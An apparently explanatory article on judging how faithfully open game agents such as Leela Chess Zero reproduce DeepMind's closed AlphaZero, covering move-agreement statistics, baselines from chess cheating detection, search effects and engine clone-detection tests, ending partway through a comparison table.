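# Testing how faithfully open game agents reproduce closed originals from behaviour alone

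## Closed game-playing systems and their open reproductions

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, announced it in December 2017. A year later, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had lost six of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. DeepMind published papers about AlphaZero and a selection of its games, but did not release the program. Outside researchers who want to study the internals of such a system therefore use programs that volunteers or other companies have built from the published description. The best known of these for chess is Leela Chess Zero.

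AlphaZero is a closed original, meaning a game-playing system whose weights (the learned numbers in its neural network) are unavailable to outsiders. Leela Chess Zero began as an open reproduction, meaning a system with public weights that other people trained independently by a method modelled on the original's. It is hard to establish how closely Leela Chess Zero resembles AlphaZero, because outsiders can see only what AlphaZero did in public.

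### How an AlphaZero-type agent works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program built around a single neural network, written as (p, v) = f(s). The network takes a position s and produces two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. This distribution, p, is called the prior because the program has it before any look-ahead. The value head gives one number, v, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (win).

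The network's input includes the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, point out that such a network may therefore evaluate the same position differently depending on how it was reached. Puzzle diagrams show only the current position, so anyone who tests an open network on them has to supply the earlier ones.

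AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest prior. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, which the developers of the open program wrote, sets out the loop. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, the search stores the new prior, and the value travels back up the path and updates the average of every move along it. At each fork the visit takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

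Q + C · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

For each move, Q is the average value of its visits so far, P is its prior, N is its number of visits and N_total is the number of visits to the position before it. The constant C sets the weight of exploration. If C is 2 and the position has had 100 visits, a move with a prior of 0.5, 60 visits and an average of 0.10 scores about 0.26. A move with a prior of only 0.1, five visits and an average of 0.15 scores about 0.48, so the next visit goes there. The exploration bonus shrinks as the move gets more visits, and the move then needs a good average to keep the highest score. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

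Training feeds the results of the search back into the network. The program plays games against itself and draws each move from the visit counts, which form a distribution π. Once a game has ended with result z, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a prior that departs from the search's distribution, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, while 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games. Because the weights start out random and the self-play includes deliberate noise, two runs of identical code produce different networks.

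An agent of this kind can be compared with another on at least two behaviours, the moves its network prefers without search and the moves it plays with search. Even the network alone can choose moves in more than one way. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy player, which takes the move with the highest prior, against a value player, which runs the network on the position after every legal move and takes the best result. The two can choose different moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects puzzles that a middle layer of a Leela network solves and the final prior gets wrong. In 97% of them, the same network's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy head's preferred move. A report that two agents choose the same move therefore means little unless it states which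 output chose the move and how much search was used.

### What the public has of AlphaZero

The largest single release came with the full paper in *Science*. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of that paper, offers 210 chess games against Stockfish and 100 shogi games against the engine Elmo for download, along with experts' selections. DeepMind had already published ten chess games in 2017, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*. The combined total of 220 chess games matches the number on the Chessgames database's page *AlphaZero (Computer)*.

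This is a small, selected part of what AlphaZero played. ChessBase's *the full alphazero paper is published at long last* (December 2018) notes that the paper gives results for 1,000 games. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), one contributor complained that DeepMind had held back the games in which Stockfish used an opening book.

All the released games show the combined play of the network and a very large search. AlphaZero had three hours per game, spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move and searched about 60,000 positions a second. It therefore searched for about nine minutes, covering about 32 million positions, before its first move of a game. An outsider cannot determine the network's prior for a position from the move alone.

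AlphaZero's other published outputs are more scattered. The 2017 preprint plots how often AlphaZero chose each of 12 popular human openings during training, and gives match results and an expected line of play from each. For their book *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, many more than anyone can download, and the book prints some of its evaluations as well as its moves. Later DeepMind papers add further scores and statistics. For one of them, a team led by Thomas McGrath that included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik also trained probes, small models that read a chess concept from the network's internal activations.

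The public has no access to AlphaZero's weights or original training code, and cannot submit positions to it. Outsiders therefore cannot choose test positions that would distinguish between two rival accounts of how AlphaZero plays. DeepMind did publish training pseudocode with the *Science* paper, as the Leela Chess Zero blog reported at the time. DeepMind later added a version of AlphaZero to OpenSpiel, its public library of games for research, and Birchfield told a chess programming forum about this in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. The OpenSpiel code is a reimplementation, so users can train a new agent of the same type with it but cannot recover the one that beat Stockfish.

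There is no sign that any of this changed in 2026. In September 2026, the page on which Silver and colleagues had announced the full paper still listed neither weights nor code. Plaat (2026) states in *Learning to Play*, a textbook dated October 2026 on its title page, that DeepMind has not yet published its code, but the preface is dated April 2020 and the statement may be just as old.

"AlphaZero" also refers to more than one network. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the two main publications probably describe different runs, at least in Go. In the preprint, AlphaZero took eight hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, while in the 2018 announcement it took 30 hours. A comparison therefore needs to give a date for the closed system as well as the open one.

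### How outsiders rebuilt it

The open projects began with Leela Zero, a Go program that Gian-Carlo Pascutto modelled on AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, then adapted it to chess under the name Leela Chess Zero. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project made up for its lack of computing power by using volunteers' machines, which download the latest network, play games with it and upload the games to a server. The server regularly produces new weights from the accumulated games. Anyone may use the code under a free licence.

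Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, treat this history as a case study in how science can check a result when its owners withhold what others need to repeat it. DeepMind trained its chess network in nine hours. The volunteers needed months, but they reached the level of the best conventional engines. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that this confirms DeepMind's method more firmly than shared code would have, because the outsiders had to make the ideas work on their own. This is a good argument for the method, but we can infer much less from it about the particular network DeepMind trained, since a sound method can produce different networks.

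They date the release of Leela Chess Zero to late 2017, but it was announced in January 2018. They also write that DeepMind withheld the network's architecture, but the supplement to the 2018 paper describes it.

The volunteers had to guess several details. Leela Chess Zero's *training run reset* (August 2018) said the next run would set the search constant C to 5, a figure the team took from the original AlphaGo because the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers gave none. After the full AlphaZero paper came out, a Leela developer who posts as crem found that it disagreed with its own pseudocode. In the paper, the program samples its training moves in proportion to visit counts, apparently for the whole game, but the pseudocode stops this after 30 half-moves. Crem asked Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's authors, about this in the thread *Alphazero news*, and Lai replied there that training sampled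 moves this way up to move 30.

Crem also asked whether the search works with values from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, the difference in value between two moves is half as large, so the same C gives exploration twice the relative weight. If untried moves start at 0, the search treats them as draws on the −1-to-1 scale but as losses on the 0-to-1 scale. Leela's developers may therefore have trained its early networks with a procedure that differed from AlphaZero's in ways they could not have known about.

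Facebook's ELF OpenGo reimplements AlphaZero for Go, with public code and weights. KataGo, another open Go agent, started from the same method, adopted some techniques from Leela Zero and other projects, and added many of its own.

### Copies, reproductions and successors

An open program can be related to a closed one in three different ways, one of which is copying. A copy contains the original's code or weights, so whatever is true of the copied part in one program is true of it in the other. Copying can be partial. The chess engines Deus X and Allie shared Leela's code for running networks on graphics cards, and this was enough to start an argument about clones at the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main computer chess tournament. Leela is very unlikely to have copied AlphaZero, whose weights never became public, so any resemblance between them has to come from the shared method or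 from chess itself.

An independent reproduction has the same design as the original but is trained separately. The closest case in chess is the T30 family of Leela networks. Like AlphaZero's, they are convolutional networks, which process the board through many layers of small local filters. Hammersborg and Strümke chose them for this reason, and because the project has published checkpoints from all stages of training. They say in one place that T30 uses AlphaZero's architecture and in another that it is "almost identical". Some of this inconsistency may come from how blocks are counted, since they list 20 residual blocks (pairs of layers with a shortcut around them) for T30, while the Chessprogramming wiki lists one convolutional layer followed by 19 blocks for AlphaZero.

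Leela, a successor, has moved away from the design. In 2022 it switched to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, so every square can now exchange information with every other square in a single layer. The T82 network that Sandmann and colleagues examined is one of these transformers. The developers also report that the value head now gives separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, that a third head estimates how many moves remain, and that the search treats untried moves differently.

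| Chess network | Body | Training | Relation to AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One convolutional layer and 19 residual blocks | Self-play from random weights | Closed original |
| Leela T30 | 20 residual blocks | Self-play on volunteers' machines | Independent reproduction |
| Leela T82 | Transformer with 15 layers | Self-play games by Leela networks | Successor |
| Leela-CF | Transformer with 191 million parameters | Stored games from an earlier Leela run | Successor |

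Monroe and colleagues trained the last of these on games that an earlier transformer had played with search, rather than on its own games. The engine was more than 100 rating points stronger with this network than with a convolutional Leela network of similar size. In early experiments, they also found that new networks were almost equally strong whether their training games came from convolutional networks or transformers, so strength is a poor guide to which kind of network produced the games.

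The literature does not always distinguish these relations. Monroe and colleagues call Leela "an open-source recreation of AlphaZero" in the same section that presents their transformer. The label fits the project's origins and T30, but not the transformer.

### From the open network to the closed one

Hammersborg and Strümke give the practical reason for using open reproductions. McGrath's team had found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, but nobody else could repeat the work without the network, so Hammersborg and Strümke used Leela's models as "stand-in alternatives". Other papers aim for broader conclusions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyse the computation of a Leela transformer and present the results as insight into the mechanisms of "superhuman systems" in general. *Road to Perfection* (2021) examines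 Leela's endgame mistakes to learn about AlphaZero-style players as a class.

In each case, someone finds something inside an open network and wants to claim that it also holds for a closed one. Suppose a probe on T30 shows that the network represents a threat to the queen by its tenth block. Transferring this finding to AlphaZero relies on reproduction fidelity, the closeness of the reproduction to the original. The claim requires internal fidelity, but apart from the few internal results that DeepMind has published, outsiders can measure only behavioural fidelity. They can compile a behavioural fingerprint of each agent from its moves, openings, puzzle scores and results, and compare the two. Whether agreement between the fingerprints justifies a claim about AlphaZero's tenth block depends on how often networks that play alike also compute alike.

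## Move agreement on published games and positions

Move agreement, the share of positions in which two agents choose the same move, is the simplest comparison in a behavioural fingerprint. Anyone with AlphaZero's published games and a computer that runs Leela can measure it, but no one appears to have published the result of replaying all of AlphaZero's published chess games through an open network. The nearest attempts are a hobbyist's test on 40 Go moves and a comparison of AlphaZero with Leela in a single chess position. Much more data exists on how often unrelated chess players and engines choose the same moves, and it suggests that a high percentage is easy to get.

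### Replaying the games

A replay has five steps:

1. Collect the games and mark the moves that AlphaZero chose. According to the chess site chess24, an opening book supplied the first moves in 100 of the published games, and those moves do not count.
2. Fix the open agent's network, settings and search budget.
3. Feed each game to the open agent from the first move, so that its network receives the preceding positions as well as the current one.
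4. At each of AlphaZero's turns, record the move that the open agent would play. Then make the move that AlphaZero played, even if the two differ, and continue.
5. Divide the number of matches by the number of positions counted.

The search budget is the hardest setting to choose. AlphaZero searched fewer positions as its clock ran down, from about 32 million before the first move to about 12 million before the twenty-first, ignoring any time added per move. Leela plays differently with a few thousand positions per move than with millions. A tester should therefore report agreement at several budgets, including the network's prior without search.

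An engine may give different answers even when its settings are identical. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, found that measures of similarity to an engine change with search depth and, when the engine runs on several processor threads, from one run to the next. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, avoided this by running their engines on a single thread to a fixed depth and preventing them from carrying information over between positions. If Leela has to run on several threads, the tester can replay the games twice and measure how often it chooses the same move both times.

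### Which positions to count

When a player in check has only one legal move, any two agents will agree. Agreement on recaptures is nearly as uninformative. If 30% of positions have an obvious move that every strong agent plays, two agents that agree on 60% of the rest have a raw agreement of 72%, and two that agree on 50% of the rest have 65%. The obvious moves make the agents in each pair look more alike than they are and shrink the difference between the pairs from ten percentage points to seven.

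On *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, a University at Buffalo website he maintains, Regan argues that a player's match with an engine on a clear standout move is much weaker evidence than a match on a move the engine slightly prefers to many close alternatives. In his example, the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov lost quickly at a 2009 tournament and protested that his opponent's moves matched those of Rybka, then the strongest engine. Regan and his co-authors found the moves relatively obvious, so a match was likely anyway.

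While designing a test for copied engines, Don Dailey proposed in the forum thread *Clone detection test* to run 50 programs on every position and discard the positions where they all agreed. Another participant objected that picking positions brings its own risks and that a larger sample would overcome the noise. A larger sample would not lower the inflated percentage, however, because it would contain the same proportion of recaptures. Picking positions does carry a risk if the two agents under comparison are among the 50, because the filter then removes some of their own agreements. The tester should therefore use other engines to choose the positions.

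Openings and decided positions need separate treatment. CSSLab (2020), a University of Toronto group that builds engines to predict human moves, dropped the first ten half-moves of each game because players have often memorised them. AlphaZero never studied human openings, but the same early positions can recur across games, so a tester should count each one only once. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta also ignored positions once an engine put one side more than three pawns ahead. An agent's choice of move matters little when several moves win easily.

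Some of the remaining disagreements are also trivial. A king going from a2 to c1 can pass through b1 or b2, and the two routes may be equally good. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro therefore use a more lenient measure, the coincidence value. The page for their software, the University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*, defines it as the share of a player's moves, after the opening, that the engine rates as highly as its own first choice. They pair it with the average error, the mean gap in evaluation between the engine's best move and the move played, in hundredths of a pawn. In their sample line of output, a player with 22 analysed moves has a coincidence value of 0.41 and an average error of about 19.

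If Leela evaluates the moves, a low average error would mean that it rates AlphaZero's moves almost as highly as its own. Any two very strong players would probably also have a low error, so this measure is fairer than counting matching moves but less able to distinguish a reproduction from an unrelated strong engine.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Leela matched 70% of AlphaZero's moves. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often two strong engines agree when neither follows the other's design (the unrelated-engine baseline). We also need to know how often two training runs of AlphaZero's own code would agree (the retraining baseline).

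A standard way to correct for chance agreement is the kappa statistic:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than expected and 1 when agreement is perfect. Statisticians usually compute expected agreement from how often each judge uses each category, but this is difficult in chess because the available moves change with every position. If we assume that agents choose at random among 30 legal moves, expected agreement is about 3%, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.69. That value is far too high, since no strong engine plays at random.

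Laskos (2020), in *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, provides more realistic baselines for expected agreement. In quiet opening positions, with half a second per move, Leela chose the same move as Stockfish 11 53% of the time and the same move as Stockfish 12 64% of the time. The kappa for 70% agreement falls to 0.36 if the expected agreement is 53%, and to 0.17 if it is 64%. These baselines come only from openings, so a real test would have to measure the baseline on AlphaZero's own positions.

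Kappa also assumes that a perfect reproduction would reach 100%. A second run of AlphaZero's code would not, because the two networks would differ. A better scale runs from the unrelated-engine baseline to the retraining baseline:

(observed − unrelated) / (retraining − unrelated)

If the unrelated baseline is 64% and two runs of AlphaZero would agree on 75% of positions, then 70% agreement is more than halfway between those two figures. If the two runs would agree on 90%, then 70% is less than a quarter of the way up from the baseline. Outsiders cannot retrain AlphaZero, but they could train an open system of the same design twice and use the agreement between those two runs as a substitute.

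Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta estimate expected agreement separately for each position. An engine first evaluates all the reasonable moves. The model then gives each move a probability that depends on how far it falls behind the best one:

p_i = p_1^a, where a = exp((d_i/σ)^c)

Here p_1 is the probability of the engine's best move, and d_i is the gap in evaluation between that move and move i. The numbers σ and c describe the player's skill, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a position has only two moves and c is 1. If the moves are equally good, each has a probability of 50%. If the gap equals σ, the better move has a probability of 67%, and if the gap is twice σ, 80%. Across these three positions, the player should therefore match the engine about 1.97 times on average. The expected number of matches for a whole game is the sum of the best moves' probabilities, and the variance is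 the sum of p_1(1 − p_1) over the same positions.

The Montreal tournament of 1979 illustrates the method. Anatoly Karpov shared first place but matched Rybka's choices less often than anyone else in the field of ten. His rate was 49.9%, compared with an average of 57.5% in recent world championship events. But the model predicted only 51.1% for the positions he faced, because his games were less clear-cut and any strong player would have matched the engine less often in them.

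The same could happen with Leela. A move-agreement percentage from AlphaZero's sharp attacking games is not comparable with one from quiet openings. The model's probabilities come from human play, so a tester would have to refit the model to the games of strong engines before using it on AlphaZero.

### How humans match engines innocently

People who investigate cheating at chess have collected the best evidence on how often players choose the same moves without a common source, because they need to know how often an honest player matches an engine. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta found that top grandmasters in 167 elite games matched the engine Toga II on 56% of moves. During a run of 20 games in 1970, Bobby Fischer matched Rybka 3, an engine released in 2008, on 67% of moves, and his opponents matched it on 56%. Regan and his colleagues add that Rybka's developers may have tuned it on Fischer's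 games, which would raise his figure without any cheating.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, of the University of Kent, took games in which they could be confident that nobody had cheated and looked for the ones that a detector could most easily misclassify. *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's summary of the study, describes their method. They started with 120,000 games played up to 2005 and had Stockfish 3 analyse them eight half-moves deep. They then analysed the most suspicious games more deeply, in stages, until 250 were left for analysis at 22 half-moves.

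In a game he won in New York in 1889, Max Weiss played 26 consecutive moves after the opening that a chess engine rated as perfect. Paul Morphy played ten in a row in a game from 1857. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that false positives are a serious risk and that treating the moves of a single game as evidence of cheating is generally unsafe.

If each move has the average 57.5% chance of matching, the probability of 26 matches in a row is about one in 1.8 million. In a game so clear-cut that each move has an 85% chance, it is about one in 70. Weiss's game came from a search through 120,000 others, so it is an extreme example of innocent agreement rather than a typical one. Choosing AlphaZero's most famous games to compare with Leela's moves introduces a similar selection effect.

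*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) lists selection effects, multiple testing and dependence on context among the known pitfalls of engine agreement. Multiple testing is a danger with Leela because the project has published so many networks. Suppose a tester tries 20 networks that are all equally close to AlphaZero, and each result has an independent standard error of one point. The highest result will on average be almost two points above that network's true value.

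### Standard errors when moves come in games

Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta estimate that a game of 40 moves leaves about 25 usable decisions per player after the exclusions. At that rate, AlphaZero's 220 published games would provide 5,500 positions. If Leela matched 65% of them and every position were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 5,500) = 0.0064

or 0.64 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points.

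This is too optimistic. Positions in one game share an opening, a pawn structure and often a plan. If Leela agrees with AlphaZero's plan, it may match six moves in a row for what is really one reason. The usual remedy is to treat each game as a cluster:

SE = √[G/(G − 1) × Σ(x_g − A·n_g)²] / N

G is the number of games, x_g the number of matches in game g, n_g the number of positions counted in that game, A the overall agreement and N the total number of positions. Suppose four games have 20 positions each and 16, 10, 14 and 12 matches. Overall agreement is 65%, so we would expect 13 matches per game, and the games depart from this by 3, −3, 1 and −1. The squares add up to 20, and the standard error is √(4/3 × 20)/80, or 6.5 points. The formula for independent positions gives 5.3. (Four games are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable estimate.)

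With 25 positions per game, even a weak correlation matters, because the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two positions in the same game. If ρ is 0.05, the standard error for the 220 games rises from 0.64 to 0.95 percentage points. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) is more cautious and treats all moves from a game as correlated. It sets a minimum sample of 41,000 moves because that would cover at least 1,200 games, and it calculates the margin of error from the number of games. Under that rule, the standard error for AlphaZero's games would be 3.2 points and the interval about ±6 points, so Leela at 65% would be hard to distinguish from an unrelated engine at 60%.

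A tester can get a more precise comparison by running Leela and an unrelated engine on the same positions. For each game, the tester counts how many of each engine's moves match the published ones, subtracts the unrelated engine's count from Leela's, then calculates the standard error of these differences across games. This removes most of the variation caused by some games being more clear-cut than others. It does not correct for any bias in DeepMind's choice of which games to publish.

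### A replay of 40 Go moves

The closest thing to a systematic replay is a test in Go. In the forum thread *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms* (2019), a member posting as SHKD19 checked whether open programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, would find 40 moves played by AlphaGo Zero. The thread gives no totals for the individual programs, but SHKD19 reported with surprise that older programs had often matched AlphaGo Zero better than newer ones.

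Forty moves are too few to establish that. At 50% agreement, the standard error is about 8 points even if all the moves are independent, so the interval for each program is about ±15 points. Another member suggested that the newer programs might differ because they had become stronger than AlphaGo Zero. If that is right, an open reproduction's agreement with the original could rise as the reproduction improves, then fall once it becomes stronger than the original.

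Other members found problems that are well known in research on cheating. One examined N13, a move that none of the open programs had found. That member's copy of Leela Zero chose M12, but once N13 was on the board, it rated N13 0.3 points better. The test therefore recorded a complete miss where the program rated the two moves almost equally. Another member pointed out that the test needed a control showing how well the open programs match each other. SHKD19 agreed but did not have time to compare all 20 programs.

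Another objection was that AlphaGo Zero might have searched far more positions per move than the open programs did in the test, though the member who raised it had not checked. SHKD19 replied that all the open programs had equal limits, so search could not explain why the older ones did better. This reasonably defends the ranking, but too little search could still have lowered every program's agreement with AlphaGo Zero.

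### How search hides differences between networks

Search generally makes strong engines more alike. Laskos measured this for Leela, Stockfish 11, which evaluates positions with hand-written rules, and Stockfish 12, which uses a small neural network. One set of test positions consisted of quiet positions three moves into grandmaster openings. The other came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. The Leela network had not trained on Chess960. Each engine chose moves with minimal search (for Leela, the prior alone) and again with half a second per move.

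| Pair | Openings, minimal search | Openings, half a second | Chess960, minimal search | Chess960, half a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela and Stockfish 11 | 31% | 53% | 25% | 45% |
| Leela and Stockfish 12 | 49% | 64% | 18% | 43% |
| Stockfish 11 and 12 | 30% | 53% | 23% | 39% |

Search raised agreement in every row, by 15 to 25 points. With search, Stockfish 12 was closer to Leela than to its predecessor, even though the two Stockfish versions share much of their code. High agreement after search is therefore weak evidence of a common design.

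The programs may not converge completely on the same moves, however long they search. Asked about this by a participant in his thread, Dailey answered that many positions have two or more good moves.

Laskos also compared the move Leela preferred before searching (its prior) with the move it played afterwards. The two matched in 80% of the opening positions, and in 77% when Leela had five seconds per move, but in only 47% of the Chess960 positions. Someone who sees only Leela's moves could therefore infer its prior preference fairly often in familiar openings, but less than half the time in unfamiliar positions. AlphaZero searched for minutes before playing its published moves, so they probably reveal even less about its prior.

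Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, show how quickly search can hide a network's defect. In one of their positions, White can sacrifice the queen and force mate in two moves. Leela's prior gave the sacrifice 16% and a knight move 61%. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15. A network that gave the sacrifice 95% from the start would play the same move, so a replay would count the two as matching even though their priors are very different.

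But in another position, from a game against Stockfish 12, Leela still missed a forced mate in five after searching more than a million positions. Outsiders cannot test AlphaZero on this position, but if it missed the same mate, that would be better evidence of similarity than dozens of shared good moves, because a conventional engine finds such a mate almost at once.

A move that Leela shares with AlphaZero is not evidence of a special resemblance between them if Stockfish plays it too. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes such a move, in a sharp position from *Game Changer*. Sadler had once asked AlphaZero for White's fourteenth move there, and it moved the queen to h4, giving White an expected score of 77.3%. The move is not obvious to a human, and Sadler had chosen a knight move instead. When the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship used the opening in a match between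 Leela and Stockfish, each engine had White once, and both moved the queen to h4.

The evaluations might be more informative than the move. Sadler reports that Stockfish needed a very deep search before it showed a clear advantage for White. If Leela's evaluation showed the advantage as early as AlphaZero's did, that would distinguish both from Stockfish, even though all three play the same move.

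### AlphaZero and Leela in one position

Zhou and Riis had this kind of evidence for one position. *Game Changer* gives AlphaZero's priors and evaluations for it, and they ran a large Leela network on the same position. Almost all the squares in their list lie on the diagonals of a bishop on e4, so the candidates are probably bishop moves. The square f3 appears twice, so one of its two entries is either another piece's move or a misprint.

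| Move to | AlphaZero's prior | Leela's prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 29.77% | 6.01% | 23.76 |
| f3 (first entry) | 18.82% | 12.36% | 6.46 |
| c6 | 16.15% | 16.27% | 0.12 |
| d5 | 10.21% | 23.13% | 12.92 |
| g2 | 4.75% | 1.74% | 3.01 |
| f3 (second entry) | 3.50% | 3.73% | 0.23 |
| h1 | 4.75% | 1.41% | 3.34 |
| One further listed move | 1.20% | 8.68% | 7.48 |
| All other moves | 10.85% | 26.67% | 15.82 |

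The last row is what remains after subtracting the listed moves from 100%. Without search, AlphaZero would move to d3 and Leela to d5, so move agreement records a plain mismatch. Total variation distance takes account of all the moves:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no move in common. The differences in the table add up to 73.14 points, so the distance is at least 0.37. It could be larger, because the last row combines moves on which the two priors may differ in opposite directions. If the priors have no moves in common in that row, the distance is 0.47. Researchers still dispute which of several possible measures is best, as Regan notes on his website.

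Zhou and Riis report that AlphaZero and Leela both chose d5 after 64 nodes of search, but AlphaZero rated it much further above c6. AlphaZero gave d5 a win probability of 87.1% and c6, its next-best move, 77.3%. Leela gave the two moves nearly equal win probabilities, 71.6% and 71.2%.

It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero would have played d5 at that point, because it plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest value. Its overall evaluation was still only 65.7%. If that is an average over all 64 visits, at most about a fifth of them can have gone to d5, unless many others went to poor moves not in the list. After 256 nodes the overall evaluation was 74.1%, which fits a search that had by then concentrated on d5 and c6.

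The overall evaluations converged later. They were 9.1 points apart after 256 nodes, 4.2 after 1,024 and 0.4 after 65,536. After about 4.2 million nodes, which AlphaZero could search in a little over a minute, AlphaZero's evaluation was 73.5% and Leela's was 73.1%. From this, Zhou and Riis conclude that Leela "effectively replicates AlphaZero's capabilities in chess".

This position cannot support such a broad conclusion. Zhou and Riis chose a single position where they consider d5 the best move, and long searches by strong engines tend to find the best move. They also give no figures for Stockfish in this position. If Stockfish also played d5 and put White's chances at around 73%, the agreement would reflect the position and be very little evidence about Leela.

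The networks also differ considerably. Leela's had 30 blocks with 384 filters each, while AlphaZero's had 20 blocks with 256 filters each, so the main body of Leela's network was more than three times as large. Leela's also had an additional kind of layer. Zhou and Riis note that Leela networks of AlphaZero's size are generally weaker.

They have a better argument for similar strength. They report that Leela matched AlphaZero's performance against Stockfish 8 on comparable hardware, with one minute per move. But agents of equal strength can have different priors, and in this position the priors differ considerably.

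The distance of 0.37 does not show that Leela is a poor reproduction, because some of it may come from the larger network and some from random differences between any two training runs. DeepMind has not published the priors of a second AlphaZero run for this position, so nobody outside the company can tell whether two AlphaZero runs would differ by less than 0.37.

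## Tests built to detect copied engines and policies

Chess programmers have compared engines by their moves since at least 2010, mainly to catch plagiarism. A copy test is meant to show whether one agent contains another's code or weights. Before such tests existed, tournament directors relied on expert judgement, which *Plagiarism detection in game-playing software* (2009) describes as difficult, subjective and rarely clear-cut.

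Copy tests cannot directly measure the fidelity of an honest reproduction of AlphaZero, because it is not a copy. But years of testing have produced a lot of data on how often related and unrelated agents choose the same moves, and on what affects how often they agree.

### Dailey's similarity tool

In January 2010, Don Dailey, who worked on the engines Doch and Komodo, had a group of engines choose a move in each of 1,000 positions, with a tenth of a second per position. He then counted how often each pair of engines chose the same move. He and Larry Kaufman had collected the positions years earlier to compare the playing styles of engines and humans. In a later thread, *Similarity Detector Available*, Dailey explained that the positions came from correspondence games and that he had removed those where many programs clearly agreed. Few of the remaining positions had a tactical solution,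 so the choice depended mostly on an engine's preferences.

| Pair | Relationship | Same move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.6 with 0.1 and 0.25 seconds | Same engine | 84.6% |
| Stockfish 1.6 and 1.5 | Successive versions | 67.1% |
| Rybka and RobboLito | Suspected derivative | 65.5% |
| Toga and Fruit | Acknowledged derivative | 63.6% |
| Stockfish 1.6 and Glaurung | Engine and its ancestor | 59.5% |
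| Rybka and Doch 1.2 | Separate engines with an author in common | 59.4% |
| Stockfish 1.6 (0.25 seconds) and Fruit | Unrelated | 51.4% |

Dailey reported in *Clone detection test* that the test was right in every case if he treated pairs with more than 594 matches as related. But he chose that cut-off after seeing the results, and the nearest pairs on either side of it were only one match apart. With 1,000 positions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a new set of positions could easily have reversed the order of those two pairs.

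Dailey released a public version with 2,000 positions, and a later one had more than 8,000. The Chessprogramming Wiki compares the test to medical screening and treats a score above 65% as a reason to investigate further. Dailey thought a low score was fairly good evidence that an engine was not a clone, and advised great caution about a high one. One critic in the same thread had found 65% agreement between engines he was sure had nothing in common.

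Another critic, who posted as BB, described a more specific test of the engine Toby Tal, using ten positions that each had several ways to checkmate in one move. Toby Tal chose the same mate as RobboLito in all ten. Since every mate wins at once, the choice probably depends on a detail such as the order in which the program lists its moves. A copy inherits such details, which there is no reason to expect in an independent reproduction.

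### Rybka, Fruit and their relatives

In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections* (2011), Hair ran the larger version of Dailey's tool on dozens of engines. He tried to cancel out differences in strength by doubling an engine's time for every 100 rating points it was weaker. Houdini 1.5, the strongest, had 10 milliseconds per position, and Fruit 2.1 had 381. For a baseline, he used 37 engines that did not seem closely related. Their 666 pairs agreed on 45.7% of positions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

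Several engine pairs outside the baseline scored much higher. Many involved Fruit, whose source code was public, or Strelka, which programmers widely regard as a derivative of Rybka 1.0.

| Pair | Same move | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 1.0 and RobboLito | 71.2% | 9.9 |
| Loop 2007 and Fruit 2.1 | 71.1% | 9.7 |
| Onno 1.0.4 and Fruit 2.1 | 67.8% | 8.7 |
| Rybka 1.0 and Strelka 2.0 | 66.8% | 8.7 |
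| Rybka 3 and RobboLito | 59.2% | 5.4 |
| Rybka 2.3.2a and Fruit 2.1 | 57.3% | 4.7 |
| Rybka 1.0 and Fruit 2.1 | 56.9% | 4.7 |

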